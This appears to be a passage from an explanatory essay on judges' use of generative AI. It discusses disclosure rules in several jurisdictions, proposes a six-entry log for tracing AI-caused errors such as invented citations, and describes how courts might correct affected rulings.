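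Most rules let judges decide whether to disclose their own use of AI. Under the guidance for England and Wales, judges are not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. The interim guidance for US federal courts suggests considering whether to disclose AI use. In California, courts that allow generative AI must label material for the public if it consists entirely of AI output, so a few human edits would remove the need for a label. In Brazil, judges may decide whether to mention in a ruling that generative AI helped to write it, but the court's internal system must record the fact automatically.

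The main argument for telling the parties about AI use is that they otherwise cannot challenge the presumption that the judge thought independently. A party who knew that a tool had summarised the deposition could check the summary against page 41. Opperman argued on principle that a judgment must reflect the judge's considered view and not the output of a process whose origin remains hidden.

Opponents can point to the secrecy of deliberation. Judges do not tell the parties which clerk wrote the first draft or which result they initially favoured, and they would think less freely if they had to. In Quebec, arbitrators have a legal duty to keep their deliberations confidential. But Sheehan explained that this duty exists to ensure that the award reflects only the arbitrator's opinion, so an arbitrator who let a model form that opinion would have difficulty invoking it. He also warned that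 a decision-maker may breach the duty by entering case material into an AI tool.

A more practical worry is the stigma of disclosing AI use. A judge who discloses that a tool corrected the grammar may invite an appeal, while a colleague who used one for the whole ruling and didn't disclose it avoids that risk. This would make the most candid judges look the worst and teach others not to disclose.

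Disclosure may also do little to uncover errors. A worker who reads "The court used AI in preparing this ruling" won't learn from it that the three-year deadline is missing, and one who already knows about the deadline doesn't need the notice. Legal databases now have AI built in, so a strict disclosure rule could soon put the same sentence at the end of nearly every ruling, and people would stop reading it.

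A general label on each ruling seems to offer too little to outweigh its drawbacks. Two narrower forms of disclosure are more useful. A court can publish a list of the tools it uses and the tasks it uses them for, so that lawyers know, for example, that a model writes its deposition summaries. And when a party points to a specific defect, such as a citation to a case that doesn't exist, the judge can explain where it came from. Judges can do this without revealing how they weighed the evidence, if somebody in chambers kept a record.

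### A minimal log

In Georgia and Johannesburg, the appeal judges could not find out how the false cases got into the rulings. The origin of lawyers' errors is often just as unclear. Vaquill lists the AI tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified" in 466 (79%) of its 587 American cases involving lawyers. A log with six entries would have let the four courts answer most of their remaining questions. The examples below come from the forklift driver's case, with a clerk who had caught the missing exception.

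| Entry | Example | Use after an error |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | The court's drafting tool, version 4.2 | To find other rulings from the same version |
| Prompt and documents supplied | "Draft a ruling on whether the claim is late", with the company's proposed order and section 12(1) | To see that nobody gave the tool section 12(2) |
| Draft as received | The saved file | To tell whether a mistake came from the tool or a later edit |
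| Changes of substance | Two years became three for eight paydays; the award rose from $0 to $3,200 | To see what chambers contributed |
| Checks | All of section 12 and Exhibit 14 read; 20 of 40 authorities looked up but not read | To know what nobody read |
| Checker | The clerk for the citations, the judge for section 12 and Exhibit 14, with dates | To know whom to ask |

Software can record the first three entries automatically. If the other three take five minutes per ruling, fifty rulings take a little over four hours. The entry for checks should list which pages someone read and which nobody read, because it is easy to type "citations verified" without verifying anything. Recording where each authority came from also helps. The false references caused the junior lawyer in Johannesburg a good deal of distress, and such a record would have shown at once that she had not supplied them.

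The log should stay with the judge's working papers, outside the public file. Otherwise, judges will fear that every losing party will demand it, and will record as little as possible in it. Under the *Morgan* cases, American lawyers could not normally use the log to probe a judge's reasoning anyway. Chambers should keep the log at least until the time for appeals has passed, and should keep entries longer if it reuses the text they cover.

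A log of AI use is most useful for finding people who never complained, because even a careless judge can keep a neat log, so it doesn't prove that the reasoning was checked. If one worker's lawyer discovers the missing deadline, the court can find the other 499 rulings that contain the same paragraph, including those of the 300 workers without lawyers.

A judge who removes an invented case from the first ruling should also find real authority for the statement it supported, or decide the point again without it. In an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers removed invented cases from a filing but left in the statements of law that those cases had supported, and the judge called it a cover-up, according to Vaquill. The federal appeal court for the Ninth Circuit tells lawyers who learn of an error to alert the court and the other side immediately and disclose the source of the error.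 Judges could similarly tell both sides what was wrong and how it happened, and leave the original ruling on file beside the corrected one.

The other 499 workers may have run out of time to appeal, and a court cannot always reopen a final judgment on its own initiative. But it can still write to them, naming the missing subsection and explaining how to apply for a new decision. Workers without a lawyer would then have information that otherwise only a well-advised opponent would have had.
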